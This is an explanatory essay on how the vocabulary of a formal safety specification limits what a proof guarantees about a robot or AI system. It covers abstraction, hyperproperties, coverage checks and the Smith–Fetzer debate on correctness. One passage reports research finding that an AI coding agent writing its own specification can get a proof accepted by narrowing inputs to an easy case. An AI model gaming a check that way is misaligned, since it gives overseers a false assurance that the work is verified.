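# How the vocabulary of a safety specification limits what a proof about an AI system guarantees

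## What a safety proof says and the terms it is written in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody ran, a proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought of. Engineers have completed such proofs for an operating-system kernel and for parts of large cloud services, and some AI researchers want the same for AI systems. People have to write the specification in terms they choose, such as "near a person" or "harm". How far does that choice limit what a proof guarantees about an AI system once the system is running in the world?

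Part of the difficulty is that "correct" in everyday use means something like "free of bugs", but in formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals in such proofs, it means only that the code conforms to its specification. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives an example. A programmer wants a function that adds 1 to a whole number, but the specification says only that a whole number goes in and a whole number comes out. A function that subtracts 1 meets that specification, so it is provably correct. A less artificial case is leftpad, a routine that pads text to a given width. Several people have published proofs that its result has the right length, on some definition of length, but this doesn't guarantee that the result fills the right width on a screen. If the text contains a Hebrew letter with several marks attached, the padding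 can come out too short.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. Three numbers describe its state at any moment: *d*, the distance in metres to the nearest person; *v*, the robot's speed in metres per second; and *h*, the height of its load. A predicate is a formal term that is true or false of a state, and the designers of this robot have two of them. *Near* is true when *d* is 1 or less. *Fast* is true when *v* is 2 or more. Their specification is a single sentence:

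for every state *s* that the robot can reach, not (near(*s*) and fast(*s*)).

The vocabulary is the full set of predicates and variables in which people write a specification and its model.

Nobody can prove that sentence from the robot's program alone, because the program only sends commands to motors, while the sentence is about the distance between bodies. The designers also need a world model, a mathematical description of the system's environment, and their proof is relative to that model. Suppose they assume that the robot never exceeds 3 m/s, that people never exceed 2 m/s, and that full braking slows the robot by 5 m/s every second. The controller reads *d* ten times a second. Whenever the reading is 3 m or less, the controller brakes the robot to 1.5 m/s and keeps it at or below that speed until a reading exceeds 3 m. The robot starts at rest.

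Whenever the robot is fast, the last reading above 3 m is at most 0.3 seconds old, because the next reading comes within 0.1 seconds and braking from 3 m/s to 2 m/s takes another 0.2. The robot and the person approach each other at 5 m/s at most, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.5 m in that time. The person is therefore still more than 1.5 m away and *near* is false, which completes the proof. In general, a proof is a chain of steps like these, each of which follows from the definitions and assumptions by rules that a computer can check.

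The proof establishes quite a lot, because it holds for any number of trips and every angle of approach, which no programme of testing could cover. Real proofs about robots take the same form but use much harder mathematics. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a broad class of controllers avoids collisions with moving obstacles, given an upper limit on how fast the obstacles move. They also had to decide what "safe" meant, and they ended up with several definitions. Under "passive safety", for example, the robot never hits anything while it is moving, but it may still stop where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid it. So they also proved a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", under which the robot leaves obstacles enough room to brake.

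The warehouse specification has holes of that kind. It permits the robot to push somebody against a wall at 1.5 m/s, because the robot is then near and not fast. Worse, it permits braking hard enough to tip the robot's load towards a worker. A free-standing load of even density tips forward when the deceleration, as a fraction of gravity, exceeds the load's depth divided by its height. At 5 m/s² that fraction is about 0.51, so a stack 0.8 m deep tips if it is taller than about 1.6 m. A robot with a 2 m stack that comes upon a worker 2.9 m ahead will brake exactly as the proof requires, and may throw the stack towards her without violating the specification. The height *h* is in the vocabulary, but neither predicate uses it and the world model has no equation for tipping. Whether the load stays upright is an unmodelled variable, meaning a feature of the world that matters to people and appears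 in neither the specification nor the world model. People who write standards for such machines know about this hazard. ISO (2020), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers tests of a truck's stability in one clause and the detection of persons in its path in another.

The word "person" also needs grounding, the rule or mechanism that ties a predicate to something in the world, such as a sensor reading or a learned classifier. The robot has a camera or a laser scanner and software that turns the signal into a value for *d*. The term "grounding" goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, where Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything by themselves, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Harnad wanted a theory of the mind, but a safety proof raises a more practical problem. The proof treats *d* as the distance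 to the nearest person, while the controller receives the distance to the nearest thing that its detector recognises as one.

Those can differ a good deal. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a widely used detector on street scenes filmed from above. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. Steep camera angles make detection harder, so a robot with a camera at floor height should do better. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which tested detectors built for driving, found that they missed people more often when any joint was out of sight. The effect was largest for the hips, knees and ankles, at about 21 percentage points on average. These joints are typically hidden when a person stands behind a low, wide obstacle, and warehouses have many such obstacles.

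In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classed her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to agency documents quoted by Euronews (2019), the software could not class anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, and there was none at that spot. Uber had no proof about this software, and the crash had other causes, including a safety driver who was looking at her phone. But the car would have satisfied the rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" up to the moment of the crash if the rule had relied on that classifier to identify pedestrians, because the software never classed the woman as one.

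### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Some specifications concern only a system's inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the usual form for neural networks. A network *f* turns one list of numbers into another. The engineer writes a condition *P* on the inputs and a condition *Q* on the outputs, and the verifier must show that for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) holds. For the warehouse robot, such a specification might be "if the reading is 3 m or less and the speed is above 1.5 m/s, the command is to brake". The verifier can check this by examining only the controller.

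This simple form requires both conditions to be about numbers the network handles. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that drives a car from camera images and must slow down when a stop sign appears. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels amount to a stop sign, and they note that machine learning would be unnecessary if anyone could. They therefore train another network to detect stop signs and put it inside the specification, which then requires the driving network to output "decelerate" whenever the detector outputs "yes". This makes the requirement provable, but it is now about whatever the detector responds to, so it requires nothing of the car when the detector misses a stop sign.

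People usually care about the outcome. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building AI systems with proofs or other quantitative guarantees of safety, distinguishes specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. "The robot brakes when the reading is low" is an example of the first kind, and "the robot is never near and fast at once" is an example of the second. To get from a command to an outcome, a proof needs a world model, which describes what the command does to the world. The proof about the warehouse robot used a world model at every step, which covered how hard the robot brakes and how fast people walk.

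ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose between turning left, turning right and doing nothing. Its engineers wrote input-output properties for the networks. For example, a network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. Researchers have used these properties to benchmark many verification tools. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that such properties do not show that the aircraft will avoid colliding, because that depends on how an aircraft responds to a turn command and on what the networks advise a few seconds later.

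So Bak and Tran added a model of flight with generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Starting from every situation in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation left, they worked backwards to see whether any path led there from a normal start. They usually found one in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's line, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds off positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. That proof also assumes that the intruder never turns.

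### The requirement gap, the model gap and the evaluation gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for sorting such failures. It was written with AI coding agents in mind, but it fits any argument that a system is safe. Stakeholders have an intent, *I*, and record some of it as requirements, *R*. The system will run in the real world, *W*, and its builders describe the parts of it they think are relevant in a model, *M*. An evaluator, *E*, accepts or rejects an implementation, *P*, by checking whether it meets *R*, assuming *M* is accurate. The evaluator might be a set of tests, a human reviewer or a program that checks proofs.

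The requirement gap is the difference between what people want (*I*) and what the specification requires (*R*). The model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. An evaluation gap exists when *E* accepts *P* even though *P* violates *R* in some situation that *M* allows.

In the warehouse, a worker who runs at 5 m/s exposes a model gap. The designers assumed that nobody exceeds 2 m/s, and a runner can be 0.7 m from the robot while the robot is still moving at 2 m/s or more. The falling stack involves both a requirement gap and a model gap, and fixing only one is not enough. If the designers add equations for tipping to the world model, the robot may still topple loads because the specification doesn't forbid it. If they instead add "the load stays upright" to the specification, they can't prove it until the model covers tipping. An evaluation gap would arise if they ran a thousand simulated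 trips instead of writing a proof, and never hit the one timing at which a bug leaves the brakes off.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it establishes that *P* satisfies *R* in every situation that *M* allows. (This assumes that the trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and axioms the proof relies on, is correct. Proof checkers do have bugs, though rarely.) The other gaps are harder to close by proof. Proving that *M* matches *W* would require a formal description of *W*, and any such description is another model, which may itself leave something out. Similarly, intent has no authoritative written form, and writing it down produces another set of requirements for people to compare with what they want. Krentsel and colleagues add that people often find out what they want only when they see a system do something they dislike. None of this is a theorem, but it is hard to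 see how a proof could close these gaps for a system that works in an open and changing environment.

One exception, from Krentsel and colleagues, is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people want only the right sum for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, *R* can capture the intent exactly, *M* can include every case, and all the gaps close, but only for that property. The circuit's timing, power use and behaviour in the heat would each need new requirements and a larger model. Proofs in pure mathematics also avoid at least the model gap, because the relevant world is the formal system itself.

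Formalising has some value even where the gaps remain. It puts in writing the assumption that nobody in the warehouse exceeds 2 m/s, so a shift manager can read it and object. A failed proof also often produces a counterexample that prompts people to re-examine the specification. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that a successful proof based on misstated requirements or a misleading model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively".

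These problems are old in software engineering, but AI has made them more pressing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that AI-written code widens the gap between what users meant and what programs do to an unprecedented scale, and that turning informal wishes into checkable specifications is now the main challenge. AI agents have also begun to write the specifications. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that prove programs correct, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the program satisfies the stated property, from validation, which checks whether that property is the one somebody asked for. An agent that writes its own specification can get its proof accepted by restricting the inputs to an easy case. If the warehouse robot's specification assumed that people always stay at least 4 m away, the proof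 would take one line and would hold even if the robot had no brakes.

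## What logic shows about proofs over a limited set of predicates

The designers of the warehouse robot proved that it is never both near a person and moving fast, but a stack of goods can still fall on somebody when the robot brakes. As a matter of logic, proving more theorems about the same two predicates cannot catch this hazard, however skilled the people or powerful the software searching for them.

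### States that carry the same labels

Verification tools usually describe a system as a transition system, which has a set of states, some of them starting states, and a relation that fixes which states can follow which. A labelling function *L* gives each state the set of predicates true in it. For the robot, a state can be the triple (*d*, *v*, *h*) of distance, speed and load height. For simplicity, suppose that each step lasts a tenth of a second, the time between two readings of *d*.

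In the states *s* = (2.9, 3, 1) and *t* = (2.9, 3, 2), the robot is travelling at full speed 2.9 m from a worker, carrying a 1 m stack in *s* and a 2 m stack in *t*. If the stacks are 0.8 m deep, hard braking will topple only the one in *t*. But *near* is false and *fast* is true in both states, so *L*(*s*) = *L*(*t*) = {*fast*}.

No formula that uses only *near* and *fast* can distinguish *s* from *t*. Such a formula is either a single predicate or built from shorter formulas with "not", "and" and "or". Each predicate has the same value in *s* and *t*. The value of a longer formula depends only on the values of its parts, so every formula, however long, also has the same value in both states.

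Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", so two states with the same labels can satisfy different formulas if their futures differ. For example, a slow robot 1.2 m from a worker and a slow robot 20 m away both have no labels, but only the distant robot can be fast at the next reading. The futures of *s* and *t* match because load height has no effect on distance or speed in the designers' model. Every move from *s* has a matching move from *t* that leads to the same distance and speed, and the same goes for every move after that. The two states therefore satisfy the same temporal formulas as well.

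The designers could separate them with a new predicate *tall*, true when *h* is above 1.6, because *h* is already a variable in the model. They can't add a predicate for "the stack has fallen", because the model has no variable they could use to define it.

The same reasoning applies beyond robots. In logic, a structure is a set of objects together with a meaning for each symbol of a language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains, a structure makes every sentence in its symbols either true or false. In an Open Logic Project example, the language has one name and one predicate, so a structure for it consists only of the objects, the object that the name picks out, and the objects of which the predicate is true. Nothing else about the objects can affect whether a sentence of that language is true. So if two structures have the same objects and give every symbol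 in a vocabulary the same meaning, every sentence in that vocabulary, including any theorem, is true in both or false in both.

Two warehouses could have the same distances and speeds at every moment, even if workers in one strap each stack to its robot and the stacks in the other stand free and sometimes fall. The designers' theorem would be true in both, as would any other statement about *near* and *fast* that is true in either. A manager therefore could not use any collection of such statements to work out which warehouse she is running.

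Logicians have long used pairs like this to show that one notion cannot be defined from others. In *Tarski on Padoa's method*, Hodges (2007) describes the technique, known as Padoa's method, as finding two models of a theory that are identical except on the notion in question. Hodges applies it to the points of a line to show that "*a* lies strictly between *b* and *c*" cannot be defined from the relation "*a* and *b* are as far apart as *c* and *d*".

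A smaller set of numbers is enough to see why. Take all numbers of the form *p* + *q*√2, where *p* and *q* are fractions, and swap *p* and *q* in each. The swap preserves sums and differences, so any two pairs that were equally far apart still are. But it doesn't preserve betweenness. It fixes 0 and exchanges 1 with √2, and 1 lies between 0 and √2, but √2 does not lie between 0 and 1. Any formula that mentions only equal distances holds after the swap exactly when it held before, so it can't express betweenness. The two warehouses show in the same way that the available predicates can't express "the stack has fallen". For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", Evert Beth also proved the converse. If no two models agree on the remaining terms but differ on a notion, that notion can be defined in those terms.

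People can draw conclusions that go beyond a theorem's vocabulary by adding other premises. Suppose the designers prove that the robot never brakes harder than 3 m/s², which is a statement about speed alone. By the law of tipping, an evenly loaded stack 0.8 m deep then stays upright unless it is taller than about 2.6 m, so a 2 m stack is safe. This is a good argument, but it depends on the law of tipping, which isn't part of the proof. If somebody loads the stack with the heavy boxes on top, the theorem about braking remains true, but the stack may fall.

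### What carries over from a simpler model

Most systems have far too many states for a tool to examine one at a time, so engineers use an abstraction, a simpler model that merges states that differ only in ignored details. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes one way to construct such a model.

1. Choose a function α that sends each state of the original model (the "concrete" states) to an abstract state. It may merge two states only if every predicate in the specification has the same value in both.
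2. Make an abstract state a starting state if at least one of the concrete states merged into it is a starting state.
3. Let abstract state *A* lead to abstract state *B* if at least one concrete state in *A* leads to at least one in *B*.
4. Give each abstract state the labels that its concrete states carry.

For the robot, α could drop *h*, so that *s* and *t* become one state. Because of the words "at least one", the abstraction is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the system it represents, and possibly more.

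If no run of such an abstraction reaches a bad state, no run of the concrete model does either. If a concrete run *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ did end in a bad state, applying α to each state would give a sequence that begins in an abstract starting state, by rule 2, and takes only allowed abstract steps, by rule 3. Its last state would be bad, because α never merges a bad state with a good one. The abstract model would then have a bad run too, and a tool that checked every abstract run would have found it.

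A proof about an abstract model does not guarantee that something good is possible in the concrete one. Suppose the robot has to be able to drive from the loading dock through an aisle to its charger, but a shelf blocks the aisle halfway. The dock leads to the west end of the aisle and the east end leads to the charger, but the robot cannot get from the west end to the east end. If an abstraction merges the two ends into a single state "aisle", the robot can reach its charger in the abstract model even though it never can in the concrete one. Some safety requirements are claims that something is possible, such as "a worker in the aisle can always get out" and "an operator can always shut the robot down". Clarke and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to a logic in which every claim about the future is about all possible paths.

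Dalrymple and colleagues, in their proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, state the condition for a sound abstraction in a more general form that allows for chance. The concrete world has states *X* and dynamics *f*, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over the states that may come next. The abstract model has states *A* and dynamics *g* of the same kind. A relation *a* links each concrete state to the abstract states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

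*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*,

where the small circle means "and then". On the left, the world takes a step and somebody then describes the result in abstract terms. On the right, somebody describes the world in abstract terms and the abstract model then takes a step. Leaving probabilities aside, the condition is that whatever can come out on the left must also be among the possibilities on the right.

The soundness of an abstraction is a relation between two mathematical models. If a worker runs at 5 m/s, the designers' proof no longer applies, but any abstraction they used is as sound as before, because their concrete model already excluded runners. Similarly, an abstraction can be sound with respect to a concrete model in which loads never fall because nobody included an equation for falling.

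The most ambitious version makes the concrete model as complete as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models that are provably sound abstractions of the laws of physics, though whether anybody can build one for an open environment is disputed. They add that even perfect physics would leave some safety questions open, such as whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that the laws don't contain. Even if the concrete model included those facts and every way a stack could fall, a sound abstraction could still merge the states in which the stack has fallen with those in which it hasn't. The coarsest possible abstraction, a single state that leads back to itself, is sound for every system, although it is useless for proving anything interesting. Soundness prevents a false proof of the stated property, but it doesn't require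 the abstraction to keep any particular distinction.

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, only the specification limits what a world model should cover. The model should include all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and should over-approximate them where that is feasible, but it need not be complete. This is sensible engineering, since no model could include everything, but it means the model can leave out whatever the specification leaves out. If the specification doesn't mention loads, the definition gives no reason to model how they fall.

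### False alarms and new predicates

Over-approximation can cause false alarms. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", lets the abstract light stay on "go" forever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. A tool that checks whether the light always turns red again will then report a failure that the real light can't have.

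Their paper turned such false alarms into a method, now a standard one, in which the tool repairs its own abstraction. Suppose a tool begins with only the two predicates in the robot's specification. It then has four abstract states, one for each combination of near or clear and fast or slow. It searches for a route from the start to "near and fast" and finds one:

slow and clear → fast and clear → fast and near.

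The tool next checks whether any concrete run follows this route. The robot starts at rest. The designers' model does not limit its acceleration, so it can be fast at the next reading, but only if the nearest person was more than 3 m away at the start. The gap shrinks by at most 0.5 m between readings, so that person is more than 2.5 m away by then. One reading later she is still more than 2 m away, which is not near. No concrete run follows the route, so the alarm is false.

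It arose because the abstract state "fast and clear" includes both a robot moving at 3 m/s with a person 2.6 m away and one moving at the same speed with a person 1.2 m away. The second robot could be near and fast a tenth of a second later, since it would still be moving at 2.5 m/s. But it could never have been 1.2 m from a person at 3 m/s, because it would have started braking long before. The tool therefore has to split the abstract state to separate these two cases, which it can do with a new predicate such as "*d* is more than 2".

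The tool then checks again and finds a longer false route, through "fast, and between 1 m and 2 m away", which leads to another split. The process can end with cuts at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 m for distance and 1.5, 2 and 2.5 m/s for speed. With these cuts, the tool can establish three facts that hold at every reading. If the robot is moving faster than 2.5 m/s, the nearest person is more than 2.5 m away. Above 2 m/s, the nearest person is more than 2 m away, and above 1.5 m/s, more than 1.5 m away. If all three facts hold before a step of the system, they all hold after it. A fast robot is therefore always more than 1.5 m from anybody, and the specification holds.

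If the model has finitely many states (say, because distances are in whole centimetres), this process must end, because every class keeps at least one state after a split. Clarke and colleagues proved that it ends with the right answer for every specification in their logic whose counterexamples are simple paths or loops. Finding the smallest adequate split is NP-hard, so they used a fast method that finds a reasonably small one. They also tested their tool on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia chip, which Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified by hand to about 10,000 lines. Two other leading tools failed to verify the design. Clarke and colleagues' tool abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a previously unknown bug.

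The tool has now added predicates that no designer wrote, but each came from a false alarm about the specification's one sentence, so the vocabulary won't necessarily grow to cover everything that matters. The tool never adds a predicate about load height, *h*. No false alarm can depend on *h*, because it occurs in neither *near* nor *fast* and doesn't affect distance or speed. Clarke and colleagues build their first abstraction from the conditions that occur in the program and the specification, and they ignore any variable whose connection to the specification is too remote. Cone-of-influence reduction, the older technique they compared theirs with, deletes every variable that cannot affect the property. For the robot, it would correctly delete *h* before the check began, since the answer doesn't depend on *h*. The tool can also build new predicates only from the variables of the concrete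 model, so it could never produce "the stack has fallen".

### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements cannot be expressed even when all the necessary predicates are available, because they concern more than one run of the system. Suppose a thief who watches the robot must not be able to tell from its route whether the load is valuable. It is easy to supply the predicates *valuable* for the load and *left* and *right* for the aisle the robot takes, but hard to say which runs are forbidden.

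Suppose a robot carries a valuable load down the left aisle. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether it sometimes takes cheap loads that way too. If it does, a thief who sees it there can't be sure the load is valuable, but if it never does, he can.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is itself a set of runs. Secrecy is a hyperproperty and can't be an ordinary property. To prove this for the robot, suppose some set *P* of permitted runs expressed secrecy. Consider a robot that may take either aisle with either kind of load. It has four possible runs. The thief can't rule anything out from any of them, so the robot keeps the secret and all four runs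 must be in *P*. Now consider a robot that always takes valuable loads left and cheap loads right. Its two runs are among those four, so they are also in *P*, and this robot would count as keeping the secret even though its choice of aisle always reveals the kind of load.

The same example shows how secrecy can be lost when engineers develop a design. In stepwise refinement, they start with a loose description that permits many behaviours and narrow it until they have a program. Each step may remove behaviours but never add any. This preserves ordinary properties, because if every run of the loose design is acceptable, so is every run of the program. It may not preserve secrecy. Suppose the loose design lets the robot choose its aisle freely, and a programmer then sends valuable loads left because that aisle has cameras. The design permits every run of the program, but the robot's choice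 of aisle now reveals which loads are valuable. Clarkson and Schneider give a simpler example, in which a programmer takes a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit and refines it into one that always outputs the secret bit.

This matters for abstraction because a concrete system may have only some of its over-approximation's behaviours, just as a finished program may have only some of the behaviours that a loose design allows. So a proof that "nothing bad ever happens" in the abstract model also holds for the concrete system, but a proof of secrecy may not. The abstract model may appear to keep a secret only because it has extra behaviours that the real system lacks.

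Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that still hold when some of a system's runs are removed. One of them is a stricter kind of secrecy, under which runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must look the same to him throughout. A robot that chooses its aisle at random fails this test, while one that always takes the left aisle passes. Two runs are enough to refute this kind of secrecy, so a tool can check it by running two copies of the system side by side and proving an ordinary property of the pair. Similarly, *k* copies are enough for any requirement that a fixed number *k* of runs can refute, but no fixed number is enough for every requirement. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits secrets into any number of shares and must never, over all its runs, output a complete set.

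The specification language must also allow such comparisons. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, point out that the standard temporal logics can refer to only one path at a time, and they introduce logics whose formulas can refer to several at once. Dalrymple and colleagues say a safety specification may contain hyperproperties, and note that the reward functions common in AI research typically can't express them. Clarkson and Schneider give another example, the requirement that a service's mean response time over all its runs be below one second. No single slow run violates this requirement, because enough fast runs can make up for the delay.

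### Checks on the specification

Most tools stop when a proof succeeds, so researchers have looked for ways to question a successful proof. The main ones change either the specification or the system and run the proof again. Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* that if the system also satisfies a changed specification, part of the original specification played no role. If a changed system still satisfies the original specification, the specification does not cover part of the system.

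*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity checking as a search for properties that hold and would still hold in a stronger form. If the warehouse designers assumed that people always stay at least 4 m away, the stronger specification "never near" would also hold, showing that speed had nothing to do with their result. Under the original assumptions, people can walk right up to a slow robot, so "never near" fails and the original specification passes the check.

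Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions, at which a list holds the number being searched for. A program calls it with positions 0 and 1 to search for 47 in a list that contains only 42 and 43. Dafny proves that the number found is 45. It can do this because it assumes the function meets its specification, which is impossible here since no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a verifier can derive anything from an impossible assumption.

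Coverage checks change the system instead. Under the definition used in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* (Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, 2001), a check flips the value of one true-or-false signal in one state of the model and repeats the proof. If the proof fails, the specification covers that signal in that state. In the warehouse, flipping *near* to true while the robot is fast violates the specification, so *near* is covered there. Flipping *near* while the robot is slow doesn't change the result, so *near* is not covered in that case.

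Flipping every signal in every state would take far too long, and much of the research has been about avoiding that. Tomb and Joshi get similar information from a single proof by having the solver list the facts it used. Anything missing from that list could have been different without breaking the proof. For a textbook binary search program, Dafny checks by default only that the program never reads outside the list it searches. Their tool found that both return statements were unconstrained, so the program could have returned any number and still passed.

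Tomb and Joshi also ran the tool on four large Dafny projects containing nearly 23,000 proof goals, and it produced about 700 warnings. Roughly three quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate steps that the proofs didn't need. The most serious problem was a contradiction in Dafny's built-in axioms, which affected one of the four projects and has since been fixed. The check added at most 6% to the running time for the typical goal. They acknowledge that the tool can miss real gaps in a specification, partly because the solver's list may include facts the proof didn't need.

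Coverage checks could have helped with the falling stack. Because *h* is a variable in the robot's model, a tool could report that the designers' proof holds for every value of *h*, which might lead a designer to ask whether tall loads really make no difference. She would have to pick this out from other things that the specification ignores for good reason. Chockler and colleagues want specifications to be much more abstract than the systems they describe, so some low coverage is normal.

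But a coverage tool can only flip signals that the model contains. If the designers add a signal *upright* for the load, the tool will show that the specification holds whether *upright* is true or false, revealing the gap. To add the signal, somebody must already have thought about loads falling over. Chockler and colleagues remark that the designer has probably also overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification, since the designer often wrote the specification. A coverage tool also would not reveal that the robot can push a worker against a wall, because the model has no variable for the wall or the force of the push.

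## The link between formal terms and the physical world

If the designers of the warehouse robot add variables for the wall and the force of a push, they may be able to prove that the robot never crushes anybody. But their theorem will be about a variable called *wall*, and it will protect workers only if that variable matches the real walls. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a proof can ever establish that match.

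### A false alarm in Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, thinks that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm of 1960, when an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. Before people write a program, they form a model of its subject, which includes some things and leaves out others. A model for giving drugs to patients may include their weight but not their taste in music. People then write both the program and its specification in the terms of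 that model. A proof shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification, so it relates two descriptions based on the same model. But the program acts on the real world, for example by injecting drugs or controlling missiles, and the proof is no evidence that the model fits that world. If the designers' model left out the moon, their specification would too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

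Smith therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Model theory, the branch of logic behind the example of the two warehouses, relates sentences to mathematical structures, so it doesn't connect a specification to actual buildings. Simulation doesn't make that connection either, because a simulator also runs on a model. Smith gives the example of traffic lights that detect cars by the metal in them. A bicycle contains too little iron to be detected, so a controller that works exactly as designed can leave a cyclist waiting at a red light.

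He also shows how hard it is to repair a specification that doesn't capture what its author intended. A program that must find two numbers whose product is 14 may return 1 and 14. If the author then rules out 1, it may return −1 and −14. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the requirement gap from the model gap, and cite Smith for the model gap.

The philosopher James Fetzer reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. People can prove facts about an algorithm by deduction alone, but they can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer concludes that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". In the warehouse, Fetzer would worry that a chip overheats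 and the command to brake never reaches the motors, while Smith would worry that a worker comes running round the corner when every part of the robot works.

### The replies

Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in Ardis, Basili and colleagues' *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published it. They complained that Fetzer cited nobody who had promised an absolute guarantee about a physical machine. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone.

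The logician Jon Barwise repeated Hoare's remark in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a survey of the dispute, and a reader pointed out that he had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". In the correspondence that followed, Barwise replied that these words don't settle the matter, because an "environment" can be a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer's objection applies if Hoare meant the surroundings. If he meant a model, Hoare was right, but the result is only as useful as the model is accurate.

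Barwise regards verification as applied mathematics, in which people prove theorems about a model and experience gives them reason to trust it. He thinks models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work. He also reports an argument by three defenders of verification that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. Models of a system's users and surroundings are much worse, and Barwise considers these far harder to model than the solar system.

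This is a good answer to Fetzer but not to Smith, whose examples all concern the surroundings. Fetzer wrote in a later newsgroup post that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and Barwise disagree little in principle. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary, and few people who verify software think so. Paulson asked a developer of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, what his team still tests. The developer listed, among other things, code assumed correct in the proof, the kernel's speed, and whether the verified functions are the ones people intended.

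Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects to Smith's broader claim that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject. A scale model in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles an aircraft only in some ways. But somebody who counts five oranges in a bowl has described them accurately, even though she has left out their colour and taste. Ladkin is right that leaving something out doesn't necessarily make a statement false. The warehouse theorem is still true if a stack falls on somebody, but it doesn't protect workers from falling stacks.

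Smith's argument applies to any program that acts on the world, whether it runs a thermostat or a missile-warning system, so we can't use it to predict which of the two is more likely to fail. It establishes that somebody has assumed the link between model and world. We can learn how often that assumption fails only by observation, and the rate must be far lower for a logic gate than for a crowd of people.

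### Whether physics can supply the link

More recently, Steve Omohundro, who wrote the proposal for guaranteed-safe AI with Dalrymple and colleagues, has replied that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary life: the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. Engineers and chemists have their own formal models, which experiments and calculations connect to the underlying physics. Researchers have begun to write some of these models in a form that a computer can check. A world model could then rest on well-tested laws instead of a designer's guesses.

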